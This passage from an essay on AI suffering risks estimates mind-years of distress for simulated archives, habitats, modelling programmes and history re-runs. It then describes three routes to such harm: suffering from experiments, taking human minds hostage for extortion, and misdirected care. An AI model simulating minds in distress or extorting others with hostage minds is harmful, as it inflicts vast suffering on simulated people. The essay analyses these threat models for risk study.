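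- *Habitat:* it keeps a population of 10,000 alive for 1,000 years, and they are distressed 30% of the time.
- *Modelling programme:* it asks a trillion questions about people, and answers each by running 10,000 models for ten seconds. The models are distressed 1% of the time.
- *Re-runs of history:* it simulates a world of a billion people for 1,000 years, and does this 1,000 times. They are distressed 10% of the time.

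| What the AI runs | Mind-years of experience | Mind-years in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 114 | 57 |
| Habitat | 10 million | 3 million |
| Modelling programme | 3.2 billion | 32 million |
| Re-runs of history | 1,000 trillion | 100 trillion |

The people in the archive spend the largest share of their time in distress, but the archive has by far the smallest total time in distress. The models in the modelling programme each exist for ten seconds and are nearly always fine, but together they spend ten times as long in distress as the people in the habitat. The share of time in distress can't exceed 100%, so making the habitat as bad as possible would only roughly triple its total. The number of runs has no such limit, and if the AI asked a thousand times as many questions, the modelling programme would reach 32 billion mind-years in distress.

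Energy wouldn't prevent this. Even at the highest estimate of what brain emulation requires, the modelling programme would use about six years of the Sun's output. The re-runs would use nearly two million years' worth, but a galaxy of 100 billion stars like the Sun would produce that much in ten minutes.

Whether the models feel anything matters much more. If there were a one in 1,000 chance that such brief models are conscious, the modelling programme's expected total would fall to 32,000, far below the habitat's. The 30% for the habitat is also very uncertain. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta who were more satisfied with their lives than an outsider might expect. But the study focused on how people judged their lives, not on how often they felt bad, and other research finds that people often don't fully recover from losses such as disability or the death of a spouse.

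Most of these examples fall far short of an s-risk. If 100 billion people have lived an average of 30 years each and spent 10% of that time in distress, human history contains 300 billion mind-years of distress. The habitat would take 100 million years to match that. The re-runs would exceed it more than 300 times over, but this comparison leaves out animals, which have presumably added a great deal to the suffering on Earth so far. Mild fear and agony also count equally in these totals, so a smaller number of mind-years could still be worse.

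### How the routes differ

Even a strictly indifferent AI could cause suffering as a side effect of seeking information through experiments and re-runs of history. It could do this without ever meeting anyone. Destroying every brain scan wouldn't reliably prevent it, since the AI might be able to build its models of people from text and video. But the AI has a reason to stop once it has its answers.

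Taking human minds hostage only works if another party cares about them. The more civilisations would rescue humans, the more targets an AI has for extortion, so the kindness that might save people could also endanger them. The AI doesn't benefit from the suffering itself, and would normally rather have its demands met than carry out its threat.

Misdirected care requires goals close to human values, which an AI that only wants cubes doesn't have. Better alignment could make this kind of suffering more likely at first, by bringing an AI's goals that close without making them safe. An AI that wanted a certain kind of mind to exist would have no reason to stop making such minds, unlike an experimenter. If it used a billionth of the galaxies within reach for this, it could run about 10²¹ human minds at once, even at the highest estimate of what each requires. If 1% of them were in distress at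 any time, each year would add 100,000 times as many mind-years of distress as all the re-runs in the table combined. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 article, most future suffering can be expected to come from a few rare scenarios in which things go very wrong. An AI that wanted vast numbers of human minds but didn't care how they felt would be one such scenario.
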